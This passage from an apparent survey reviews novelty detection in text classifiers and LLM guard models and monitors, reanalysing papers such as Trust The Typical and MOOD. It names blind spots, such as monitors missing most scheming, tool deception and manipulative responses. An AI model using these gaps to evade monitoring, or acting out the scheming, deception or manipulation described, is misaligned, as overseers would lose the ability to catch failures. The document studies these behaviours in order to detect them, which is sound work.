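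### Does fine-tuning harm detection?

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning on the known classes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts misclassified as known when the threshold accepted 95% of known texts. The fine-tuned figures are for ordinary classification training.

| Known texts | Unfamiliar texts | Score | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned |
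|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | Mahalanobis | 0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | Nearest neighbour | 0% | 41.0% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Mahalanobis | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Nearest neighbour | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | Mahalanobis | 93.9% | 46.7% |
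| Some news topics | Other news topics | Nearest neighbour | 84.5% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning made it harder to detect texts from a different source, but easier to detect new topics from the same source. Before fine-tuning, texts from the same source formed one cluster. Fine-tuning split that cluster by class and moved unfamiliar texts towards the classes they most resembled. As training continued, accuracy on the known classes improved but detection of texts from other sources got worse. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early as a compromise.

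Podolskiy and colleagues, by contrast, found fine-tuning crucial. The two findings are compatible because out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 have the same style as the known ones and differ only in meaning. This is a reason to fine-tune for open-set recognition, though Uppaal and colleagues tested only one pair of datasets with new classes from the same source. Even after fine-tuning, nearly half of the new-topic texts passed as known.

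*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) reports that adapting a model to the known texts without class labels improved detection. The harm from fine-tuning may therefore come from teaching the model to separate the classes rather than from further training in general.

### Discovering new topics in 12 languages

Costache, Dragomir and colleagues (2026), in *MOSLD-Bench*, built a test of the full open-world cycle from 960,438 texts in 12 languages, most of them news articles. For each language, a classifier learns four topics and then faces three test sets, each of which adds two to four new ones. Their system processes each test set as follows:

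1. Calculate an energy score for every text and set aside the 15% with the highest scores.
2. Group those texts with k-means.
3. Find ten words that are typical of each group, and use the embedding of that word list as the group's centre.
4. Keep the 40% of each group nearest to its centre, and retrain the classifier with these groups as new classes.

The table compares the system's accuracy with that of a classifier that never learns new topics. The researchers score the discovered topics by matching them to the true ones.

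| Language | First test set: original classifier | First test set: with discovery | Third test set: original classifier | Third test set: with discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.7% | 90.6% | 28.5% | 53.3% |
| English | 57.0% | 72.7% | 28.5% | 43.0% |
| French | 34.0% | 88.9% | 17.9% | 41.0% |
| Romanian | 45.2% | 44.3% | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| Turkish | 51.8% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 36.2% |

The original classifier gets every new topic wrong, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Even so, discovery did not help in Turkish and made almost no difference in Romanian. Accuracy also fell as topics accumulated and was below 55% in every language on the third test set. The languages are hard to compare because each has its own source, topics and version of BERT.

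Always flagging 15% of texts is a weakness because nobody knows in advance what share will be unknown. Costache and colleagues' survey gives this as the reason thresholds are hard to set. If the English topics are equally common, 43% of the first test set is new, so step 1 can catch only about a third of the new texts. The 16-point gain in English is close to what that limit would allow. In French the gain was 55 points, so retraining must have helped the classifier recognise many articles that step 1 had missed.

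New groups are easier to describe in text than in images, because the words suggest a name. *WOT-Class* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also used words to decide how many groups there were. The method starts with 100 clusters, finds the most typical words for each, and removes a cluster if its words overlap with those of a more coherent one. With only ten labelled examples per known class, its average F-measure across seven datasets was 23 points higher than the best earlier method's. Its groups still did not always match the categories people had chosen.

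### Large language models and "none of these"

A user can also give a large language model a list of classes and let it answer "none of these", which avoids setting a threshold. Few studies have tested how well this works. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier studies of text clustering with language models used CLINC150 but left out its out-of-scope queries. That paper keeps 1,000 of these queries alongside 4,500 known ones and treats "none" as their correct label. A method that never answers "none" can score at most 82% on this test.

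The comparison with a large language model in *MOSLD-Bench* is also limited. It uses GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and covers only two languages and one test set because of the cost.

CLINC150 can test whether a model rejects ordinary requests that fit none of the categories it is given. It is a weaker test of how the model handles categories it has never seen, because the queries have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data. Repeating Miller and colleagues' experiment, which removed the right label from the list, would show how often current language models choose a wrong label instead of "none of these".

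### Length, language and overlapping labels

Distance scores and softmax thresholds work on text much as they do on images, and they have the same trouble detecting new categories that resemble the ones seen in training. Some other sources of error are more specific to text.

Text length can affect detection. The probability of a whole text falls with every added word, so a long text can look unusual just because it is long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens. Short texts offer less evidence of their topic. In *Text Classification with Novelty Detection*, Qin, Hu and Liu (2020) tested DOC with three of ten classes known. Its F-measure was 67% on Chinese news articles and 54% on English headlines. Length is only one possible reason for the gap, because the articles also had five times as many training examples per class. Comparing each text with stored examples of the known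 classes raised the scores to as much as 82% on the articles and 65% on the headlines.

A familiar request in another language could look like an unknown intent, much as a change of style can. CLINC150 can't be used to test this because all its queries are in English, according to *oos eval*, the dataset's documentation. *MOSLD-Bench* does not test it either, because it uses a separate model for each language.

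The documentation also states that each CLINC150 query has a single intent, but real texts often fit several labels. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) separate uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by vague or unusual wording. They combine the two to predict which of a system's decisions are wrong, so that people can review those first. On a scale where 0 is no better than random review and 1 is perfect, the combined estimate scored 0.73 on CLINC150, compared with 0.52 for an estimate based only on the quality of the text. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the scores were 0.79 and 0.17.

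The larger gain on Yahoo Answers may reflect how much its topics overlap. An article about the economic effects of an election fits both politics and economics, so a classifier may assign low confidence to each label. If the system treats low confidence as a sign of novelty, it will flag the article as unknown even though both topics appeared in training.

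## Can distance from known text reveal new kinds of harm?

A guard model is a classifier that labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on the harms they know about, so it may miss a kind they have never seen. An open-set approach might catch new kinds of harm without needing any examples of harm. It treats safe text as the only known class, measures how far each new text is from that class, and flags any text that is too far away.

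Using distance from known text to find new kinds of harm works only if harmful text is unusual, and if unusual text is harmful often enough to make flagged text worth checking. Three studies from 2026 tested versions of this idea. All report some success, but their own figures cast doubt on both assumptions.

### How Trust The Typical works

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector called T3 from about 40,000 safe prompts. The prompts come from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are public collections of ordinary requests and instructions. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into a normalised embedding.

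For each encoder, T3 compares a new text with $m$ reference texts and with the other texts in its test batch. It draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's $k$-th nearest reference neighbour. It also draws a ball around the new text, which reaches the $k$-th nearest text in the batch. The balls yield four statistics, two of which share their names with the unrelated measures used earlier:

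| Statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new text lies inside any reference text's ball |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | The share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new text's ball contains any reference text at all |

With three encoders, each text gets 12 numbers. T3 then learns which combinations are typical of safe text. One version fits a mixture of normal distributions, and the other uses a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most examples of a single class. A text with an unusual combination gets a high novelty score.

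The method is fast. Checking a small language model's output about every 20 words as it wrote increased the running time by 1.5% to 6%. That experiment did not measure detection.

### What the headline figures measure

Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. They define this as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers imply the reverse, the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it passes 95% of safe ones. On their OR-Bench test, which has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's figure is 22.17%. That is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, and no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. On another test, with 46 harmful prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46.

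The figures therefore seem to be the share of harmful texts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. Missing only 2.0% would still be excellent, but it does not support the claim that T3 greatly reduces false alarms, because every detector in the comparison has the same false alarm rate.

The table gives this share for T3 with the one-class SVM and for several alternatives. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer, and PolyGuard and DuoGuard are guard models. Davidson contains hateful and offensive posts, CivilComments contains toxic comments, and AdvBench contains direct harmful requests. XSTest contains unsafe requests that closely resemble harmless ones.

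| Harmful texts missed | OffensEval | Davidson | CivilComments | AdvBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 17.2% | 17.3% | 87.6% |
| Perspective API | 51.7% | 10.7% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 73.8% |
| PolyGuard | 53.2% | 22.2% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 87.1% |
| DuoGuard | 75.2% | 61.7% | 67.4% | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.0% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
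| OpenMax | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The paper's summary compares T3 with "the best baseline", but the miss rates it gives, 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson, are DuoGuard's. Perspective API had lower miss rates of 51.7% and 10.7%. Compared with Perspective API, T3's advantage on Davidson is about threefold, rather than the nearly eighteenfold that the summary implies. Perspective API also did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments.

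OpenMax was at a disadvantage because it requires scores for several classes, and safe text is only one class. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate safe text from artificial background text and gave its outputs to OpenMax. Mahalanobis distance needs no such workaround, but it also failed. In a separate comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, however, it reached an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 62% to 73% on the six toxicity tests. Its performance evidently depends heavily on which texts represent "safe" and "harmful".

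T3 is also sensitive to its set-up. In experiments with larger encoders (4 and 8 billion parameters), it missed 28% to 41% of OffensEval.

### Harm, or just a different source?

In the toxicity tests, the safe texts are requests to an assistant, and the harmful ones are mostly posts and comments from the internet. The two groups differ in style as well as harmfulness, and a change of style is much easier to detect than a change of meaning. A detector that only recognised social media posts would score well on OffensEval. Testing on harmless posts from the same collections would have exposed such a detector, but the researchers used only the harmful ones.

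OR-Bench provides a fairer test, because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, and the safe ones sound risky enough that language models sometimes refuse them. After training on 3,500 of the safe prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 91% to 93%, depending on the version, and missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. This is the best evidence that T3 detects something related to harm. However, Llama Guard 3, a guard model trained on known harms, missed only 15% at the same false alarm rate.

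WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have supplied a second test of this kind. But the researchers took their safe texts from the usual mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and counted every adversarial prompt in WildGuardMix as harmful, including those its makers had labelled harmless. T3 missed 37% to 38% of the resulting set, so detection was not easy even though the two groups of texts came from different sources.

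The tests on specialised fields have the same flaw. T3 reached an AUROC above 99% on policy violations involving computer code and human resources, but the safe texts were general requests. Because these included no harmless questions about code or hiring, T3 may have been detecting the subject rather than the violation.

Languages are a similar case. T3's AUROC was about 98% in all 14 languages of one benchmark, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm leaves a "language-agnostic geometric signature". They say the safe data were in English, and the tests included no harmless text in the other languages, so a detector that flagged all non-English text would have scored about the same. AUROC was equally high on harmful English text, so language cannot be the whole explanation, but that text also came from a different source than the safe data.

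When safe and harmful texts look alike, T3 has little to work with. On XSTest its AUROC was 58% with the one-class SVM and 68% with the other version, while DuoGuard reached 84%. On HH-RLHF, a collection of paired responses in which people marked the one they preferred, no method did noticeably better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses as safe text and the rejected ones as harmful. They blame the result on the "safe" half, which contains a lot of profanity. Yet a response can also lose such a comparison merely by being less helpful, so this test says little about harm. (Their appendix lists HH-RLHF among the sources of T3's own safe training data, although the main text does not.)

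They are more encouraged by a test on 46 prompts that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught all but two. The safe texts in that test were 250 prompts from Dolly, so the harmful and safe prompts again had different authors.

### When a new harm arrives alone

T3's recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the batch. This matters for new kinds of harm because the first example may arrive among thousands of ordinary requests.

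Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k = 1$. Two safe texts, at 0.5 and 1.5, are already in the batch. If a third safe text arrives at 2.4, its nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.9 away. Its ball contains the reference texts at 2 and 3, so recall is one half and coverage is 1. If a harmful text arrives at 10 instead, its nearest neighbour in the batch is 8.5 away. Its ball is much larger but contains the same two reference texts, so recall and coverage are the same as for the safe text.

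If there is a second harmful text at 10.2, the ball around the first shrinks to a radius of 0.2 and contains no reference texts, so recall and coverage both drop to zero. These two statistics reveal the first harmful text only because the second is nearby.

The same is true in any number of dimensions. Suppose the reference texts and the rest of the batch are independent draws from the same distribution of safe text. If we rank them by distance from the new text, every order is equally likely, wherever the new text lies. The number of reference texts closer to it than the $k$-th nearest batch text therefore has the same distribution whether the new text is safe or a lone harmful one. Only precision and density can distinguish the two cases.

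An experiment by Ganguly and colleagues shows how much T3 relies on the batch. In four tests, it missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful texts when it used all four statistics, but between 21% and 35% when it used only precision and density. The harmful texts in each test came from a single benchmark, so each was tested alongside many similar texts. In practice, T3 might work well against a wave of similar attacks, but a sudden wave of harmless messages about a news event could look much the same.

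### Withholding failures on purpose

Testing whether a guard model can detect new harms is hard because its makers have usually trained it on every kind they could find. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own. Their benchmark, MOOD, has about 85,000 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe and leaves out seven kinds of failure. An automated check flagged few examples of those failures in the training data, and most of the flagged examples were errors by the checking model.

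The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from 2024. The researchers trained it as a guard model, then fitted a normal distribution to its internal activations on safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis distance from that distribution served as the novelty score. They combined the two as

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

and chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar harms. The threshold allowed 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations. Neither setting relied on any of the withheld failures.

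Another version used perplexity as the novelty score, computed by a model trained to predict safe conversations. The last column shows results for a guard model trained on the original data plus the other six kinds of failure, with no novelty score.

| Share flagged | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
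| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 51.8% |
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | Not given |

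Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance raised average detection from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include the familiar harms as an eighth category. For the seven withheld kinds alone, detection rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, so the system still misses more than 60% of unfamiliar failures.

The size of the gain depends on the threshold. By the published averages, it is about 1 point at a false alarm rate of 0.5% and 12 points at 2%. (The appendix with these figures gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the main result.)

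Adding novelty scores sometimes helped more than using a bigger model. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both novelty scores averaged 36.7%, while a plain 32-billion-parameter guard from the same family averaged 36.0%. But the two scores together added less than half a point with the largest Gemma model, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained poorly.

More varied training data helped more than either novelty score. When trained on six kinds of failure, the guard detected an average of 51.8% of the seventh. The similarity between the two kinds of tool deception explains part of this result, but not the rise in scheming detection from 37% to 82%. Feng and colleagues warn against relying on variety alone, because it hardly helped with insecure code and its effects differed between models. The same objection applies to relying on distance alone.

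Their analysis of the activations suggests why distance helps detect some harms more than others. In a 32-billion-parameter guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling responses fell along the same line, so they did not look new. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from it, and distance brought the largest relative gains on these two, though detection had started near zero. Perplexity has a different weakness, because one false statement about a tool barely changes the average over a long conversation.

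### Harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues also tested the monitors on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The plain guard model flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4% of them, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The same monitor caught 1.8% of insecure code. It scored a harmless joke in Swahili as much farther from known text than a program with a security hole.

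Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance score reduced the false alarms to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such errors once they have checked that the unfamiliar conversations are harmless. This is a small example of the open-world cycle working well, but 7.6% is still well above 1%, and Swahili is the only harmless kind of unfamiliar input they tested. A real service would receive many others, and its developers would have to discover each one from the false alarms it caused.

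Perplexity was a better compromise. It added about 5 points on the withheld failures, compared with 7 for Mahalanobis distance, and flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

### Distance between sparse features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, looked for a better space in which to measure distance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Their lists have 16,384 features, and in some of the models roughly 100 are active at a time.

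The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Let the language model respond to about 206,000 safe inputs, and record its activations at the end of each response.
2. Convert the activations into sparse features and group them with k-means into 50 to 200 clusters, depending on the model.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often in the safe data as a whole.
4. For a new response, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the differences from it across the kept features.

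If $z$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the nearest centre and $M$ the set of kept features, the novelty score is

$$s = \sum_{j \in M} \left| z_j - \mu_{c,j} \right|$$

The second method learns a separate set of features for each cluster and measures how badly they reconstruct the original activations.

The method uses clusters because similar texts tend to activate the same features. In LLaMA3-8B, 22 directions were enough to capture 90% of the variation within a typical cluster, using that cluster's most common features. Distances are more reliable when they leave out noise from thousands of irrelevant dimensions.

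The harmful responses came from three sources: harmful requests, hateful language, and a pool of adversarial attacks. The table shows averages over the three.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B: AUROC | LLaMA3-8B: detection at 5% false alarms | Five larger models: average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common features | 93.7% | 45.7% | 90.4% |
| Features learned per cluster | 91.2% | 45.0% | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 40.9% | 89.3% |
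| Mixture of normal distributions | 90.6% | 38.1% | 90.3% |
| Simple classifier trained on labelled harm | 97.2% | 90.5% | 98.6% |

The sparse methods are only slightly better than the older ones, and the mixture of normal distributions had the highest AUROC of any method without labels on two of the six models. On LLaMA3-8B, the trained classifier catches about twice as much harm at a usable threshold, although the gap in AUROC looks modest. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of these same harms.

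The ablations by Chen and colleagues do not clearly support their claim that cluster-specific structure is essential. Choosing the most common features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC from 90.4% to 79.0%. On LLaMA3-8B, removing feature selection altogether made no difference.

This test controls for source better than most of T3's. The safe data include harmless examples from the collections that supplied the harmful requests and hateful language, as well as the model's own refusals of the adversarial attacks. But this makes the harms less new to the detector, because it has learned from safe responses to the same kinds of input it is tested on. The researchers also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled harmful examples, so the detectors depend on such labels slightly more than they appear to.

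A harder test added two harmless collections that were absent from the safe data: everyday situations to complete and ordinary requests for help. The table shows what the simpler method flagged at a threshold that also flagged 5% of familiar safe text.

| Language model | Harmful text flagged | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 5.1% | 73.0% |
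| LLaMA3-8B | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 29.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.4% | 62.2% |

On five of the six models, the detector flagged a larger share of the harmless text than of the harmful text. The detection rates were lower than in the main test, perhaps partly because the researchers pooled all the harmful text here instead of averaging over the three sources. The AUROC ranged from 26.5% to 75.0% when the unfamiliar harmless text was included.

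Chen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the scores separately within each cluster of text, since harmful text and unfamiliar harmless text tended to fall in different clusters. They fitted the rescaling to labelled samples of 1% of each kind, roughly 3,100 harmful and 540 harmless examples. The AUROC rose to at least 96% on every model, and the method flagged no more than 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text.

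That is useful for a developer who can label a small sample, but it no longer tests detection of unknown harms, because the sample comes from the same collections as the test data. A classifier trained on the labels did almost as well, with an AUROC of 95% to 98%. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised detectors with ones trained only on safe data.

### Why harm is not one region

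Embeddings place texts close together when they share a topic, style or purpose, but whether a text is harmful often depends on a smaller difference. A nurse who asks which medicines are dangerous together may use nearly the same words as someone planning a poisoning. A fraudulent email succeeds by looking like an ordinary message from a bank. Harmful texts also cover many subjects, from chemistry to dating, and each has far more in common with harmless texts on its own subject than with harmful texts on other subjects. Harmful texts can therefore be pictured as many small clusters, some well inside the region that safe text occupies.

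In the tests by Ganguly and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 23% on XSTest, so the harmful requests usually looked more typical than the safe ones. Chen and colleagues found that every model had clusters in which harmful text lay closer to the centre than safe text did. When harmful text is closer than safe text, changing the distance threshold cannot correct the ranking.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This may be true of attacks that use strings of odd characters or elaborate disguises. But a plainly worded request for help with a new kind of fraud doesn't need to deviate, especially if the model's developers never thought to train it to refuse such requests.

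Text can also be new in many ways that have nothing to do with harm. People write in other languages, pick up new slang, ask about last night's news and paste in file formats the developers have never seen. In the terms of Boult and colleagues' theory of novelty, nearly all of this causes no regret.

Even a good novelty detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 10,000 are harmless but unfamiliar and 100 contain a new kind of harm. A detector flags 90% of both groups and 1% of everything else. Reviewers then receive 90 conversations with the new harm, 9,000 unfamiliar harmless ones and about 9,900 familiar ones, so roughly one flagged conversation in 210 contains the new harm.

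Adding the harmless new text to the reference data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, would remove many of the 9,000. But it could also make harmful text in the same language or on the same subject look familiar. The guard model would then have to catch that text without help from the distance score. Feng and colleagues did not test harmful conversations in Swahili, so the size of this effect is unknown.

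Distance is better suited to services with a narrow purpose. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the known text and subjects such as philosophy and cooking as the unknown, nearly every method separated the two almost perfectly. A mathematics tutoring service can reject a question about cooking without anyone deciding whether it is harmful.

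## What else can catch a harm the moderation model was not trained on?

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, and 100 of them contain a new kind of harm. Its monitor catches 45% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, so reviewers receive about 10,000 flags a day, of which 45 are real. The 45% catch rate is somewhat higher than the 38% that Feng and colleagues' guard model averaged on withheld failures with Mahalanobis distance added. Sorting the flags better can help reviewers find those 45 sooner. Once they have recognised the new harm, they can use other tools to search for more of it.

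### Finding 45 messages among 10,000

Suppose the reviewers can read 600 flags a day. The table shows how many of the 45 real cases they would read under each way of choosing which flags to read.

| How reviewers choose 600 flags | Real cases read |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.7 on average |
| Three from each of 200 equal groups, with the new harm spread evenly across them | 2.7 on average |
| Three from each of 200 equal groups, with the new harm almost filling one group | About 3, which lead to the rest |
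| The 600 most severe, if 80% of the new harm ranks among them | 36 |
| The 600 most severe, if the new harm ranks no higher than other flags | 2.7 on average |

A random sample would include at least one real case on about 94% of days. But a reviewer who sees two or three odd messages among 600 may not realise that they belong together. Clustering shows the connection if the new harm has its own subject or wording. It helps little with harmful messages that imitate ordinary ones, because both end up in the same groups. Pooling a week of flags would give the program 315 cases to group instead of 45, but reviewers would find the harm later.

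Ranking conversations by severity requires a score that works for the new harm. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, suggest reading conversations in order of the highest score their classifier gives them in any of 14 harm categories. This order is sensible for familiar harms, but a conversation with a harm that fits none of the 14 could land near the bottom of the list.

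None of these methods recovers the 55 cases the monitor missed. Those cases are scattered among about 990,000 unflagged messages, so reviewers who read 1,000 a day would find one roughly every 18 days.

### Active learning at OpenAI in 2022

OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem when it built its early moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so labelling messages at random would have produced very few examples of either.

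The team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. The team chose some messages at random, some that scored above a threshold in a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

The test started with 6,000 labelled examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 messages from real use, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67% with active learning and 0.03% with random selection, a 22-fold difference.

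These gains are for categories the model already scored. Labellers see a harm with no category of its own only if it appears in the random stream or resembles a known harm. If such a harm occurred in 100 of every million messages, even 2,000 purely random messages per round would include a case only about once every five rounds. Sampling from clusters of unlabelled messages would depend less on the existing categories, but Markov and colleagues did not try it because they had limited computing power.

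The team also used GPT-3 to generate artificial examples for categories that had few real ones, but examples from real use helped more. On hateful content, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.42 with public data alone. It rose to 0.55 with 69,000 artificial examples, and to 0.84 when the team added 60,000 labelled messages from real use.

### Classifiers that read a policy

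A traditional moderation classifier infers its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that instead receive a written policy together with the content. The model reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

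The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are based on an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts on policy questions. In an internal test with several policies at once, an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better on this test than the much larger gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better.

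OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be the better choice for complex risks. The model's reasoning also takes time and computing power, so it is hard to run the model on all the content on a platform.

Ovalle and colleagues' results support both points. Their classifier, from the company Reflection, learned its 14 categories from about 60,000 labelled records and 107,000 records scored by a larger model. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests. The best competitor, a general-purpose model given the same policy in its prompt, caught 66.1%. Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, nearly matched the classifier's F-measure at default settings (88.5% against 88.8%) but caught only 46.6% under the 5% limit. Reasoning models tend to give verdict probabilities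 close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms.

The benchmark favours Reflection's classifier, because Reflection created the benchmark and based it on the policy the classifier was trained on. A 5% limit would also allow 50,000 false alarms a day in the example above.

The main advantage of a policy reader against a new harm is speed. A developer who notices a new kind of fraud can describe it in a paragraph and start looking for it at once, without collecting examples, but someone has to notice the fraud first. A novelty score can flag unfamiliar inputs without a description, but it does not indicate whether they are harmful.

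The monitor and a policy reader can work in sequence. Suppose reviewers identify the new harm in the example and write a rule for it. Suppose also that the policy reader, using this rule, catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.3% of other messages. If it checked only the monitor's 10,000 flags, it would return about 40 real cases and 30 false alarms. Running it on all million messages would find 90 real cases, including many that the monitor missed, but would also produce 3,000 false alarms.

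Checking every message may be affordable when messages are short. In *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of moderation systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) paid about 11 cents to run the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on 1,400 prompts, or roughly $80 per million. Long conversations and detailed policies would cost more.

OpenAI often uses a small, fast classifier to pick out content in sensitive domains, such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. This saves computing power, but harmful content outside those domains may never reach Safety Reasoner, which could have recognized it.

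People can also name new harms while labelling data. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) let annotators choose "Other" and describe a harm that fitted no existing category. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, manipulation and fraud.

### Do the models follow the policy?

A model can give the right verdict without using the policy if it already classifies the content as harmful. *LPG* (2026) describes a test for this that deletes every rule an unsafe example breaks and changes the correct answer to "safe". A model that relies on its existing classification instead of the policy will still answer "unsafe" and get the example wrong.

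*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut by rewriting policies in invented terms. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with an average of about 20 rules each, and the model has to name exactly the rules a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The figure fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the same policies used fictional concepts.

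Exact match is a strict test because the model must judge every rule correctly. If a policy has 20 rules and errors are independent, a model that is right on each rule 97% of the time gets all 20 right only 54% of the time. By the same calculation, an exact-match rate of 12.9% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per rule. That may be good enough to flag a conversation for review, but a policy that covers a new harm will contain unfamiliar concepts.

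Newer models are smaller and cheaper to run. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), released in August, has 3.8 billion parameters and answers yes or no to a policy question about text or images. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 71.8% accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model on DynaBench, a test of user-defined policies. *UniGuard* (2026), with 0.6 billion parameters, had a higher F-measure than Qwen3Guard, a guard model of the same size, by 18 points on DynaBench and 61 points on a second test with unseen policies. But Qwen3Guard was built around a fixed list of harms. DynaBench is also an imperfect test of safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of its rules are ordinary instructions, such as a ban on emojis.

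Some models accept written category descriptions but are not open to new categories. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) put these descriptions into the input of a very small model, so a user can choose which categories to check. They claim this flexibility only for combinations of the supported tasks and labels, which include 14 kinds of harm.

### Leaving a category out of training

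Few published tests remove a whole kind of harm from a guard model's training data and then measure how well the model detects it. Apart from MOOD, the clearest is by Islam and Surdeanu (2026) in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They picked four risk topics at random from a public dataset, removed every training example of those topics, and retrained their small classifier. The table shows the retrained classifier's F-measure on each topic.

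| Topic | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

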